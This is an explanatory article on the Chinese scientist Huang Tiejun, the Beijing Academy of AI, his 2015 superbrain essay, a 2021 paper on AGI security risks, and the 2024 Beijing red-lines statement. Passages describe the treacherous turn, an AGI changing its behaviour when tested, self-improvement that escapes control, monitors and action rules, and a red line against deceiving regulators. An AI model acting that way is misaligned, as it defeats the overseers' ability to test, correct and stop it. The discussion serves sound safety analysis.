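# Huang Tiejun and his public statements on the risks of artificial general intelligence

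## Huang Tiejun, the Beijing Academy and the 2015 essay on a machine brain

Huang Tiejun (黄铁军, born in 1970) is a Chinese computer scientist and a professor at Peking University who specializes in machine vision. He chairs the council of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI, 智源研究院), a state-backed non-profit research institute, and was its founding president. Since 2015 he has also written and spoken about machines that would match or surpass the human mind, and about the risks they could pose. He has backed a pause in AI development and a set of red lines, meaning things that no AI system should do or be able to do, whatever the benefit. Over the same years his institute built some of China's first large AI models. In 2026 he called full control of AI unrealistic.

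Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the wide range of tasks people can do. Some definitions, including a stricter one that Huang discusses, also require self-awareness. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

### From video standards to the Beijing Academy

Huang studied computer applications and then industrial automation in Wuhan, where he finished a doctorate in pattern recognition in 1998, according to Peking University's *Tiejun Huang*. He spent roughly the next eight years at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Peking University's *Huang, Tiejun* dates his move to Peking University to June 2007, while Peking University's *HUANG Tiejun* gives 2006 and lists him as a full professor from 2009.

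Much of his earlier work was on video coding, which compresses video so that it is easier to store and send. Devices must follow a common standard to play the compressed video, and whoever owns the patents in that standard can charge for its use. Huang worked on China's own national standards. A recruitment notice from his research group, SpikeCV (2025), credits him with ending the high patent fees that foreign owners had charged the Chinese video industry. That claim is promotional, but the state did give him a second prize for scientific and technological progress in 2012, and another for invention in 2017, for methods of analysing and compressing large stores of visual data. He has also written regularly for the public, with more than 50 essays on the humanities and popular science alongside about 300 academic papers, according to the notice.

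BAAI was founded in November 2018. Wang Zhongyuan, previously a vice-president at a large internet company, became its president in 2024, and by June 2025 Huang's group was listing Huang as chair of its council. In *AI浪潮录｜王仲远* (2026), an interview with Beike Caijing (贝壳财经), the finance desk of the *Beijing News*, Wang said that in its early years BAAI looked a lot like OpenAI: a non-profit in which the president runs the institute under the leadership of a council. Huang has therefore moved from running the institute to chairing the council above its president.

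Wang describes BAAI's purpose as doing research that universities can't do and companies won't. Large models fitted that description in 2020, when the institute began to work on them. A large model is a very big neural network that learns from huge amounts of data, usually by next-token prediction, which means guessing the next unit of a sequence, such as a piece of a word, from what came before. BAAI released its first, Wudao 1.0, in March 2021, about twenty months before ChatGPT. The *China Youth Daily* reporter Jia (贾, 2026), in *一场关于AI创新与未来的对话*, calls it China's first very large model system. A second version followed the same year, and a third later.

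Huang told an audience in June 2026 that experts in China and abroad had already made progress on such models before BAAI started, and that it took resolve to invest real money in them. Wang was more modest, telling Luo (罗, 2026), in *AI的下一场革命，智源“押注”世界模型*, that BAAI was a follower in the era of language models. BAAI may have contributed more through its people. Tang Jie, Yang Zhilin, Liu Zhiyuan and Wang He all took part in its projects and went on to found Zhipu, Moonshot AI, ModelBest and the robotics company Galbot. Chinese commentators call the institute the Whampoa Academy of AI, after the military school that trained many of China's twentieth-century commanders.

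The state backs BAAI, but Wang told Beike Caijing that the companies it has incubated also bring in new research money. When a project is ready to become a business, BAAI hands it to the market and moves on. By June 2026 it had handed language models over to firms such as Zhipu and ModelBest and shifted its main effort to world models, which Wang defines as predicting the next physical state of the world, whereas a language model predicts the next token. Chen Boyuan, an undergraduate who leads one of the world-model teams, told Luo that the core vision of his work at BAAI is to build an AGI that exceeds human intelligence.

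It is hard to judge how much Huang's remarks on risk reveal about China. He is a senior scientist who heads a state-backed institute, but he doesn't make policy, and his statements don't commit the government to anything. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an English-language newsletter post on Huang and two of his peers, explains that prominent people in China generally avoid voicing beliefs that conflict with Communist Party guidelines and sometimes repeat a message on instruction. It adds that experts have considerable room to say what they think where the leadership has not settled on a view.

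Logogram also considers whether such talk is a show for foreigners, and finds this unlikely because most of the statements come from Chinese-language platforms and events with Chinese audiences. A more plausible worry is that some experts take up AI safety to look like far-sighted members of a global scientific elite, which Logogram thinks is likelier the more recent and superficial their engagement is. This worry seems to apply less to Huang, whose essay on machine brains appeared in 2015, three years before BAAI existed, when he had no institute to promote and little fashion to follow. His silence is harder to interpret. If he never criticises a government decision on AI, readers can infer almost nothing about whether he agrees with it.

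### The 2015 case for a "superbrain"

The essay belongs to the field of brain-inspired intelligence, which tries to build machine intelligence by copying the structure or signalling of biological brains. The most extreme form of this is whole-brain emulation, reproducing a particular brain in a machine in enough detail that it works as the original does. Huang's subject was a "superbrain", a machine that would match or surpass the human brain. According to Logogram, he concluded that there is no fundamental obstacle to building one, because engineers could approximate the brain either physically, in hardware, or virtually, in a simulation.

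The standard argument for that conclusion starts from the premise that a brain is a physical object, and that what it does depends on its parts, how they connect, and the signals that pass between them. Instruments can in principle measure all of this, and engineers can in principle rebuild what they can measure. A copy that is close enough in the relevant respects should then do what the original does. Someone who rejects this conclusion has to hold either that the mind depends on something beyond the physical brain, or that living tissue does something no other material can reproduce, even approximately. Few neuroscientists would accept the first claim, and nobody has produced an example to support the second. So I think the argument in principle is strong.

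A good enough copy of a brain might think without anyone having a theory of thought, much as a photocopier can reproduce a page in a language its owner can't read. This is the main attraction of the approach, since a theory of intelligence could be centuries away. Copying may still require some understanding of the brain, however. A photocopier works because its designers knew that the ink matters and the weave of the paper doesn't, but nobody is sure which details of a brain matter. It might be enough to record which neurons connect and how strongly, or a working copy might also need the chemistry inside each cell.

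The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of their wiring in 1986. Yet when Huang wrote, almost thirty years later, no simulation reproduced everything the worm does, and a human brain has around 86 billion neurons. So copying a brain does require understanding, but of the parts more than of the whole. That is a weaker demand than a full theory of intelligence, and Huang later said outright that understanding need not come first. Jia reports that Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, made a comparison with flight on stage with Huang in 2026, saying that aeroplanes flew before people had fully understood aerodynamics. That is true, but the Wright brothers had tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel beforehand, so they understood the parts they needed.

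Huang expected the machine to match the brain and then surpass it. Logogram lists his reasons. Engineers would replicate what the brain does, and data for machine learning would accumulate. Electronic devices can in principle be smaller and faster than neurons. A machine could also run without rest or a natural lifespan, cooperate with other machines at any scale, and improve itself, with each improved version designing the next.

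Most of these advantages would carry over to a copy that nobody understands. The same emulated brain running on hardware ten times as fast would do ten days' thinking in one, and a thousand copies could split up the work. Self-improvement would be harder, because if the builders copied a brain without knowing why it works, neither they nor the copy would know what to change to make it smarter. They could still try changes at machine speed and keep whatever helps, which might go a long way. But getting from a fast human-level machine to one far beyond humans relies on the understanding that copying was supposed to make unnecessary. This lack of understanding also matters for loss of control, because people who can't explain why a machine thinks as it does will struggle to predict or correct it.

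Huang wrote that, because technology was progressing exponentially, people would know by 2025 whether machines can surpass humans. He expected AGI later, around 2045, and thought it would run on analogue hardware, in which signals vary continuously, much as a neuron's voltage does, rather than in discrete steps as in a digital chip. According to Logogram, his forecast in 2024 was still close to 2045.

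An exponential curve is a shaky basis for dates like these. It can help predict when computing power will match some estimate of the brain's, but not when anyone will have a detailed enough brain scan or know which details to keep. Even so, the 2025 date has held up better than one might have guessed. In November 2026 Wang told Beike Caijing that recent models' abilities in coding, mathematics and science already amount to AGI, at least in the digital world. He thinks AGI in the physical world is still a long way off, noting that no robot can yet pass the "coffee test", a test of everyday physical competence.

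Even if Huang deserves credit for the date, he was wrong about the mechanism. The models Wang had in mind are networks loosely related to biology that learned from enormous quantities of data, not copies of a brain. Of all the reasons in the 2015 essay, the accumulation of data contributed most to these models and the replication of the brain contributed very little. The success of today's AI is therefore no evidence that brain emulation is possible, though it doesn't refute that claim either.

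In the essay, Huang hoped that a superbrain would be less "psychologically narrow-minded" than humanity, and that people would overcome their physical limits and merge into its "even more magnificent" evolution (Logogram's translation). The first hope fits poorly with his method, because a faithful copy of a human brain would presumably inherit human pettiness along with human intelligence. If people are narrow-minded because they are mortal and compete for scarce things, a machine free of those pressures might outgrow that pettiness. But even a machine without human jealousy could have aims that are bad for people. It's also unclear whether "merging" would leave anything that today's humans would recognise as themselves.

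Huang acknowledged that he might be too optimistic. He wrote that it remained to be seen whether people would meet angels or devils, and he gave no odds. He still closed the essay by translating into Classical Chinese the last line of Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence, about seeing only a short way ahead but seeing plenty there to do. In 2015 he treated the risk more as a reason for wonder than for precautions. In a 2021 paper he returned to emulation, partly as a way to give machines human values.

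### A camera that works like a nerve cell

Huang's laboratory has applied the brain-inspired approach on a much smaller scale, to a camera. An ordinary video camera takes a series of still pictures. At 30 frames a second, a sensor with one million pixels outputs 30 million brightness values every second, even if nothing in the scene changes. Movement during an exposure blurs the picture, and a ball travelling at 100 metres a second moves more than three metres in a thirtieth of a second. A shorter exposure keeps the ball sharp but captures too little light from the dark parts of the scene. Huang (黄, 2022), in *脉冲连续摄影原理与超高速高动态成像验证*, calls this a dilemma between high speed and high dynamic range, which is the range from the darkest to the brightest light a camera can record.

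His solution drops the shared exposure. Each pixel gathers charge from the light that falls on it. When the charge reaches a fixed threshold, the pixel sends a pulse, or spike, empties itself and starts again. Many nerve cells work in roughly this way, building up input until they fire. A pixel in bright light fills quickly and fires often, while one in shadow stays silent for longer. If the threshold is *Q* and the pixel took a time *τ* to fill, the brightness over that interval is

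*brightness* = *Q* / *τ*

so a pixel that takes 40 times as long to fire is receiving a fortieth of the light. Software can then reconstruct a picture for any chosen moment from the spikes around it. Since *τ* can take any positive value, the range of brightness is infinite in theory. A real sensor has limits, because its circuits can only register spikes so fast, and a very dark pixel may take too long to fire to be of any use.

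Peking University gives the camera's speed as 40,000 frames a second, about 1,300 times the ordinary rate. The ball now moves two and a half millimetres between readings. The higher speed also produces more data, even though each pixel outputs only one bit per reading, spike or no spike, where an ordinary camera typically uses eight bits for brightness. A one-megapixel sensor read 40,000 times a second would put out 40 billion bits a second, against 240 million for the ordinary camera. Sending only the spikes would reduce that figure, more in a dark scene than in a bright one.

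The laboratory built the camera from consumer-grade sensors and circuits and connected it to a spiking neural network, whose units also send pulses when their stored input crosses a threshold. *基于普通器件实现快1000倍的相机与机器视觉* (2023) reports that the combination detects and tracks fast objects 1,000 times faster than human vision, and describes trials in assisting referees and aiming at targets. A review of the field, *脉冲视觉研究进展* (2022), also lists applications in driver assistance, defence, and the inspection of high-speed trains and turbines while they are running.

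This is a small example of the 2015 argument that a biological mechanism run on faster devices will outperform the original. It supports the part about hardware, but offers less support for copying a brain that nobody understands. Huang's team borrowed one simple principle that physiologists had worked out long before, and could describe in one line what each pixel does.

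## The 2021 paper on the security risks of AGI

Six years after the superbrain essay, Huang co-wrote *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2021), which discusses where the dangers of AGI come from, how to assess them and what engineers could do about them. The Chinese word for "security" in the title, *anquan*, also means safety, and the paper covers both accidents and attacks. All seven authors worked in computer science at Peking University. Liu Yuqing is the first author and Huang the sixth, just before Gao Wen, a senior engineer who had lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018. It's impossible to tell how much of the text Huang wrote, but four of its 23 references are to his work, including the 2015 essay.

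The Chinese Academy of Engineering, which advises the government on technology, funded the paper through a consulting project on making new-generation AI secure and "independently controllable", which in Chinese policy usually means not dependent on foreign technology. *Development Strategy for the Core Software and Hardware of Artificial Intelligence* (Gao Lei, Fu and colleagues, 2021), another paper from the project, advised the state to put AI chips and software into its top-level science planning. So the AGI paper was probably written for officials and their advisers more than for specialists in AI safety, which may be why it covers so much in seven pages, with no experiments or mathematics.

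Logogram calls the paper one of the earliest substantial discussions of AGI by Chinese researchers. It wasn't the first, since Wang Yanyu (王彦雨, 2020) had already warned in *人工智能风险研究* that ethical codes and self-regulation by companies would largely fail to contain the risks of future AI. But there can't have been many others, because Liu and colleagues complain that Chinese universities and companies were paying more attention to developing AI than to its security.

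### What the authors mean by AGI

Narrow AI needs a separate system for each kind of task, whereas one AGI could handle many. Liu and colleagues don't think engineers can build AGI just by improving narrow algorithms. They expect detailed brain research within about 20 years to supply the design for a "neurocomputer", which would process spikes, much as Huang's camera and its neural network do. In their account, AGI also involves consciousness, values and a view of the world, and it would obey people at first but increasingly make its own decisions.

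This definition is stricter than one based only on what a machine can do, partly because the Chinese title uses 强人工智能, literally "strong AI", which philosophers use for a machine that really has a mind. The English title translates it as AGI. The stricter definition makes consciousness seem necessary for danger, but a capable system without it could do just as much damage.

The paper acknowledges that Chinese scientists disagreed about whether to build AGI at all. In 2018 the machine-learning researcher Zhou Zhihua advised against working on it. Huang replied in the next issue of the same magazine that people couldn't remain satisfied with weak AI and that nothing could halt the evolution of intelligence. The paper lists both views and then discusses safeguards.

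### Where the danger comes from

Liu and colleagues name three sources of risk: models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and autonomous consciousness that people can't control.

The paper illustrates interpretability with a system that diagnoses patients. If doctors don't know which factors the system considered, they can only judge it by its record. Suppose it has been right 95 times out of 100, but has learned to recognise the scanner in the cancer ward rather than the tumour. Its record would not reveal the problem until the hospital replaced the scanner. The paper applies the same reasoning to goals. If engineers can't explain a system, they can't rule out other influences on its objective.

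The authors illustrate unreliability with two older failures. A European rocket, evidently the Ariane 5 of 1996, failed because its software produced a number too large for the space set aside for it. The same code had worked on the slower Ariane 4. In the Wall Street flash crash of 2010, a wrong assumption in automated trading led to a loss that the authors put at over a trillion dollars, though most of it was recovered within the hour. In both cases, software that was nothing like AGI did damage once conditions went beyond what its designers had assumed, and a system that acts in more situations will meet more such conditions. The authors also expect hackers to attack AGI once many people use it.

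The argument about consciousness is mostly about self-improvement. The authors think engineers can control the first version of an AGI well. But that version could write the rules for its own development, perhaps more efficiently than people could, and its successors could do the same. After enough rounds, the machine would be far beyond human understanding, and the engineers would have checked only the first version. The authors add that a conscious AGI might gradually take over human activities, and that nobody would know whether the law should treat it as a person or as property. They also call its computing abilities theoretically limitless. A machine with finite hardware and energy can't have limitless abilities, but the argument only requires that they exceed human ones.

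Logogram matches the three sources to a Western division of AI safety into assurance, robustness and specification, which DeepMind researchers set out in 2018. Assurance means being able to inspect and correct a system, so it's close to interpretability. Robustness means coping with surprises and attacks, which fits the rocket and the hackers. Specification is a poor match for uncontrollable consciousness, because a machine with a badly specified goal does exactly what its designers mistakenly asked for and doesn't need a will of its own.

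### How to assess a system

The authors propose judging an AGI by its capability, motivation and behaviour. They don't work through an example, but one might be an AI that runs a city's water supply and is instructed to keep complaints as low as possible.

To assess capability, the paper uses an image from the roboticist Hans Moravec. Tasks form a landscape in which height represents difficulty for computers, and a rising sea covers the tasks computers can already do. For example, computers may already be able to balance the pressure in the pipes but not to negotiate with the mayor. The critical point comes when computers can design AI, because people would then no longer lead the research. An assessor would therefore want to know whether the water system can rewrite its own software or only adjust valves.

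The worry about motivation is that the system might stop obeying once it no longer has to. It might find that jamming the complaints line works better than fixing leaks. Engineers can correct the system while it is weak. For a system that surpasses people, the paper cites the "treacherous turn" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in which a machine cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong.

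The 2021 paper also puts arms races and inequality under motivation, though these have more to do with the motives of an AI system's owner than with those of the system itself. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) separates the two by dividing the risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks.

Liu and colleagues compare the behaviour of people and AGI to that of a principal and an agent, such as a client who has to rely on a lawyer. They argue that an AGI could adapt its strategy to its circumstances, including a trial, so a year of running the water system perfectly in trials would be little evidence of how it would act later. This is a strong point, and it rules out trials, the most natural way of checking whether a machine is safe.

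It also undermines the paper's assessment system. An assessor can't determine the motives of a model that nobody can interpret, and good behaviour in tests doesn't reveal them. That leaves only capability to measure, but the system is a list of good questions, with no tests or thresholds for capability.

### The countermeasures

At the research stage, the authors want AGI designs that follow the structure of the brain, a mathematical account of deep learning, and close study of what each component of a model does. Logogram likens this to mechanistic interpretability, Western research that tries to explain models by their internal workings. The authors also want AGI to use meta-learning, in which a system trains on many tasks so that it can learn a new one from little experience.

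Their plan for limiting an AGI's basic values is more specific. The AGI has a value network, which guides decisions, and an action network, which carries them out. Engineers would struggle to constrain the value network, because its algorithm is complex and they can't control its data, so they should add explicit rules to the action network that block individual wrong actions. A monitor would also track the system's behaviour over time and interrupt it if it went against human values. In the water system, a rule could forbid cutting off a hospital, while the monitor might detect that a hundred small, permitted valve changes were draining a reservoir.

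Logogram likens this part of the paper to AI control, which looks for ways to use a model safely without trusting it. The comparison seems fair, and the approach was a good idea for 2021. But it depends on the monitor being able to interpret what the system is doing, which gets harder as the system becomes more capable than the people who built the monitor.

The last research measure is standardization, covering model design, training methods, datasets and security. Most of the detail is about efficiency, for example common building blocks that let chips run networks faster. Such standards would help people build AGI at least as much as control it. For security, the authors ask only for standards that are general, clear and practicable.

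Among the risks that arise once AGI is in use, Huang and his co-authors first discuss harm that people cause. They recommend better detection of deepfakes, together with legislation and training for the news industry. They also mention aircraft whose automatic systems failed when the crew couldn't switch to manual control, and warn about malicious components from outside suppliers.

They then turn to choosing an AGI's motives in advance, and here they follow Bostrom closely. John Danaher's *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014) explains that Bostrom divides control into limiting what a machine can do and selecting what it wants. The paper takes over all four of his methods for the latter, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 14* also summarizes:

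- **Direct specification** means writing the rules or goals into the machine.
- **Domesticity** means giving it goals so modest that it doesn't want to interfere with much.
- **Augmentation** means starting with a mind whose motives are acceptable and making it smarter.
- **Indirect normativity** means giving it a procedure for working out what it should value.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge difficulties with these methods. A rule against harming humans leaves open what counts as harm and who counts as human. A machine told to make people smile might stimulate their facial muscles. An augmented mind might lose its good motives as it gets smarter. They don't say which method they would choose, and go on to suggest giving AGI human values so that it avoids harm on its own.

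Finally, they call for international cooperation and cite a 2018 declaration on AI by 25 European countries as a model. They don't say what countries should agree on, such as inspections or limits on dangerous abilities, like the red lines Huang later backed. The appeal is also a little out of place in a project about technological independence.

### The objections

Logogram finds the paper meandering and at times confused, and its first complaint is that "consciousness" means different things in different places. The paper does use the word inconsistently. In the passage on self-improvement, consciousness is something like a will of one's own. In the remark about legal status, it seems to mean being the kind of thing that could have rights. In the passage on meta-learning, the authors want AGI to develop human-like consciousness, so they recommend something they have already listed as a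 source of risk.

Most of the argument still holds if one replaces "consciousness" with "goals of its own", because a machine that rewrites itself could escape control whether or not it feels anything. The authors may also have wanted to develop a humanlike mind because they thought it would be safer than an alien one, but they don't say so. Huang was still discussing machine consciousness in 2026.

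The objection to meta-learning is that it needn't make a model easier to interpret. Logogram suggests that the authors may have hoped one shared way of learning would be easier to understand than many separate skills, and replies that it could be more abstract and therefore harder. The paper's wording is slightly different, in that the authors expect the gain to come from simulating human learning. A model that copied a process scientists already understood might be easier to interpret, but scientists don't understand human learning nearly that well. Large language models are a fair test of the idea, and they support the objection, since they can pick up a new task from a few examples and this hasn't made them transparent.

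Logogram's complaint that Liu and colleagues suddenly reverse their position on values is easier to answer. They call evolutionary algorithms a feasible way to give AGI human values. The algorithms would produce rules at random, score them with an evaluation function and keep the best. In the next paragraph, Liu and colleagues write that reproducing the way people acquired their values would be extremely difficult, and possible only through whole-brain emulation.

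It looks more like careless summarizing. According to another guide from the same reading group, *Superintelligence 20*, Bostrom considers writing values in by hand, evolutionary selection, reinforcement learning (training by reward), and letting a machine acquire values from experience as people seem to. The paper covers these methods in the same order without marking where one ends and the next begins. It describes imitating the human process as extremely difficult, but someone could believe that and still think artificial selection might work.

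An evaluation function can select good values only if someone has already defined them, so the evolutionary route depends on a solution to the problem it was supposed to solve. Bostrom made this objection himself, but the 2021 paper omits it.

Their claim that the human way of acquiring values requires brain emulation has also proved a poor guide to what machines need. *Superintelligence 20* quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who thought that understanding human ethics was one of the easier problems in AI. He was right about that, since language models learned to explain and apply ordinary moral ideas from text, without brain scans. The paper doesn't discuss language models, although Huang's own institute had released Wudao 1.0 three months before it appeared. Davis also couldn't see why it would be hard to make a machine follow a morality it understood. He was too quick there, because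 it is possible to understand a value without acting on it, as a con man does with honesty.

The paper concludes that AGI should serve people passively and not learn on its own initiative, but it earlier recommends meta-learning so that AI can acquire new knowledge automatically. Logogram doesn't mention this conflict. The paper also says that if AI reaches the point of an intelligence explosion, meaning runaway self-improvement, the default result will inevitably be catastrophic, a much darker view than in Huang's 2015 essay. It proposes designing a controlled explosion. The paper mentions that some scientists advise against the research but never returns to the option of not building AGI, which would seem at least worth discussing given how unfinished the countermeasures are.

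## The 2023 pause letter and the 2024 Beijing statement on red lines

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause in training more powerful systems. Logogram lists Huang among the signatories. Five years earlier he had written that nothing could halt the evolution of intelligence, so his signature is a little surprising, although the letter called only for a pause.

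The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) describes labs racing to build systems that not even their makers could understand, predict or reliably control. The signatories wanted every lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and verifiably, while other AI research continued. If the labs wouldn't agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, checked by outside auditors, to ensure that any system following them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt".

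That is a lot to achieve in six months. The 2021 paper had already explained why it is hard to vouch for a model that nobody can interpret, and nobody was going to solve interpretability by September. The letter also gives no way to measure whether a system is more powerful than GPT-4. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had an obvious interest in carrying on, but he was right to complain, as Fortune (2023) reported, that the letter lacked technical nuance about where to pause.

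Signing the pause letter probably did little to restrict Huang's institute, BAAI. Wang has called BAAI a follower in the era of language models, and a lab that hadn't reached GPT-4's level could have kept training throughout the pause while the leader stopped. Signing never required Huang to hold back a model of his own, though that doesn't mean he was insincere.

Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman signed this one, which was easier for a lab to accept because it names a priority and doesn't ask anyone to stop anything. Logogram mentions only the pause letter in Huang's case, so there is no good basis for saying he signed the extinction statement.

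### Bombs, fertiliser and shields

Huang commented on AI risk often over the next two years. He said AI is scary because it learns "pretty much everything under the sun" and runs thousands of times faster than people (Logogram's translation). In 2023 he said that machines had already overtaken humans in some narrow ways, with sensors that could be more precise than human sense organs and language models that had more general knowledge than any one person. A year later he wondered what would be left for people to do once AI could do everything they can.

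He also distinguished sudden risks from slow ones. The first atomic bomb alarmed people at once. Chemical fertiliser caused pollution gradually, in ways that were hard to measure, and he put the flood of low-quality text from language models in the same category. The distinction is useful because a slow risk may never produce the shock that makes governments act. Loss of control could be sudden, if a system refused to shut down, or slow, if people handed over one decision after another until they could no longer take them back.

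Huang proposed investing as much in responding to risks as in development, though he doubted this was realistic. Taken literally, his proposal would mean spending half of all AI research money on safety.

In a mid-2025 interview, Huang claimed that the pause letter was the reason OpenAI still hadn't released GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 登場* (2025) announced the model on 7 August that year, almost two years after a six-month pause would have ended. In April 2025 Altman had described what sounds like ordinary product scheduling. In a post that the programmer Simon Willison quoted, he wrote that there was a "change of plans" and that OpenAI would release two other models, o3 and o4-mini, first, and GPT-5 a few months later.

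The bigger problem with the claim is that the letter was about how powerful a system is, whatever its name. Logogram points out that OpenAI released several major models in the meantime, including o1, which began the era of models that reason at length before they answer. When GPT-5 appeared, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #61* judged that it was not a big advance over OpenAI's other recent models. So the company had already delivered much of the improvement under other names. Huang may have been thinking of April 2023, when Altman said OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. But Altman criticised the letter in the same remarks, and OpenAI went on to train stronger models than GPT-4.

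The interviewer also asked whether advancing capabilities and advancing safety were contradictory. The Chinese word for contradiction, *maodun*, literally means "spear-shield", and Huang replied that one should build a stronger shield rather than blunt a spear for fear that it is too sharp. He thought people should respond to risk by speeding up defences rather than slowing down development.

Strengthening the shield is compatible with a pause. If defences are a year behind the systems they have to cope with, and labs stop sharpening the spear for six months while everyone works on the shield, the gap could shrink to six months. This is more or less what the letter asked for. But Huang's advice in 2025 was to let the sharpening continue, and the pause would have interrupted it. Logogram notes that he gave no sign of having changed his mind about the pause. He seems to have kept the same aim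 but changed his view of how to reach it, without saying so.

The metaphor also suits some risks better than others. Better security software is a shield against a criminal who uses AI to break into a bank. With loss of control, the people holding the spear need protection from it. Their shield would have to be something like the monitor in the 2021 paper, which gets harder to build as the system gets more capable, so slowing AI development may be the only way to finish the shield in time.

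Huang may resist slowing down because he expects so much from AGI. He has said its core mission is to be the "guardian" and "expander" of human civilization. In his account, AGI would deal with climate change, help people overcome the limits of their bodies, and expand into space while humans "watch over" the Earth.

### The meeting in Beijing

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first near Oxford in October 2023. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The second dialogue took place in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, with BAAI as the local partner.

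Accounts agree that BAAI helped organize the dialogue but differ slightly on who led it. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), from the American research group FAR.AI, names the group's own project, the Safe AI Forum, as the host and BAAI as its collaborator. Tsinghua AIR's *Hinton, Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin, and Others Sign Consensus* (2024) credits BAAI with initiating the dialogue and calls it the first high-level closed-door forum on AI security in China.

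On the first day the participants compared research agendas and possible regulations, and agreed on a statement. On the second day they presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee of the AI company 01.AI. FAR.AI reports that the officials were enthusiastic. This access was perhaps the greatest benefit of meeting in Beijing, and having a state-backed partner must have helped secure it.

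The newsletter AI Safety in China counts 24 signatories. Besides the founders of the series, IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, the former diplomat Fu Ying, the chief executive of Zhipu and ByteDance's head of research. Three signatories came from the partner institution, BAAI: its founding chairman Zhang HongJiang, its president Wang Zhongyuan, and Huang, who signed as its chairman. FAR.AI names Huang among those who worked on the proposals but doesn't credit him with any particular one.

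The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who also signed, told Silicon UK that there was "remarkable agreement" on the red lines. People who spend two days on AI safety tend to be worried about it already, which makes the agreement a little less surprising. But the group included people who ran companies that would have to follow the red lines.

### The five red lines

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) presents its list as incomplete, to be extended at later meetings.

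The first red line is that an AI system must not be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". This covers exact copies as well as new systems of similar or greater ability. The second forbids a system to "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence". The third is that systems should not "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. The fourth is that no system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". The last is that no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other four.

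The red lines on copying, cyberattacks and deception restrict what a system is able to do, while the line on power restricts what it does. A tester can look for an ability before a system goes into use, but may only learn about forbidden conduct after it has happened. A limit on ability is also far stricter, because a model that could empty a bank's accounts crosses the line on cyberattacks even if it never tries.

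Several key words are vague. A company's trading software increases its influence over a market, and someone would have to decide when that increase is undue. A good chemistry tutor slightly helps a would-be weapon designer, and the statement doesn't specify how much help is substantial. Such vagueness is normal for a two-day meeting, and the signatories asked for methods to make the red lines testable before there was a meaningful risk of crossing them.

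The red line against deception protects the others, because regulators who rely on tests need systems that don't fake the results. It is also the hardest to check. The 2021 paper had warned that an AGI could adapt its behaviour when tested, and a system that could consistently deceive its regulators would presumably pass a test for deception.

To enforce the lines, the signatories want governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. An international audit would check whether each country's rules met a common standard, and countries that failed would lose access to global markets for their AI. This is a clear advance on the 2021 paper's much vaguer appeal for international cooperation. However, the market penalty would work only if the two largest markets, the United States and China, applied it, and they would also be the hardest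 countries to punish.

The statement puts the burden on developers to show convincingly that their systems won't cross the red lines, through rigorous experiments, numerical guarantees or mathematical proofs. It recommends technical cooperation through visiting researchers and conferences, and calls on developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Huang's proposal of equal investment would require half, though he had doubted that this was achievable.

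### What human approval permits

The first red line allows an AI system to improve itself if people approve and assist, so how much it permits depends on what counts as approval.

Suppose a lab's model proposes 200 changes a day to the code that will train its successor. If a careful reviewer needs 15 minutes for each, the lab needs 50 hours of review a day, or six to seven full-time reviewers. A lab that employs them clearly complies with the red line. But a single engineer could also skim the list and accept every change in a morning, and that would still be explicit human approval. Or the lab could approve once, by telling the model to build a better version of itself, and leave every step in between to the model. The red line also requires human assistance, which might rule this out, but supplying the chips and electricity could count as assistance.

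The wording fits all three arrangements, but only the first gives people much control. Even careful review works only while the reviewers understand the changes. They can still reject changes they don't understand, but they have no good way of knowing which ones they should reject.

This is now a practical question for AI companies. According to Fudan University, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had written over 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's internal repositories as of May 2026. The share was in single digits before the company launched its programming tool Claude Code in early 2025. Anthropic's analysts expect humans to intervene less in the core stages of training once AI can develop its own successors. AI could then keep improving itself, perhaps faster than governments can respond.

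A lab where AI writes the code hasn't crossed the red line if staff review that code and decide when to start a training run, because writing code is different from deciding what to train. But the lab would still comply if AI did 99 per cent of the work, as long as somebody signed it off. A stricter version would specify which decisions people must make themselves and what they must understand before making them.

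BAAI has its own interest in the answer, because in June 2026 it presented AREX, an AI agent that surveys the literature, designs studies, runs experiments and writes reports (智东西, *智源大会连甩1个大脑3个大模型4个智能体，图灵奖得主：2050机器智能将主宰世界*, 2026). Such an agent doesn't breach the line just by doing research, but it might if someone set it to work on improving AREX and stopped reading its reports. Huang told reporters at the same event that self-evolution is "feasible but not controllable" (智东西, *70分钟深度对话黄铁军*, 2026).

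### What became of the red lines

The Beijing statement is not binding. Its signatories wrote recommendations, mostly for governments, and didn't promise to apply the red lines to their own laboratories. No one has to report a breach, and there is no penalty for one. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) reports Zhang Ya-Qin as saying that many governments, including China's, have used IDAIS statements as a reference in making policy. That is possible, but he helped found the series and gave no example.

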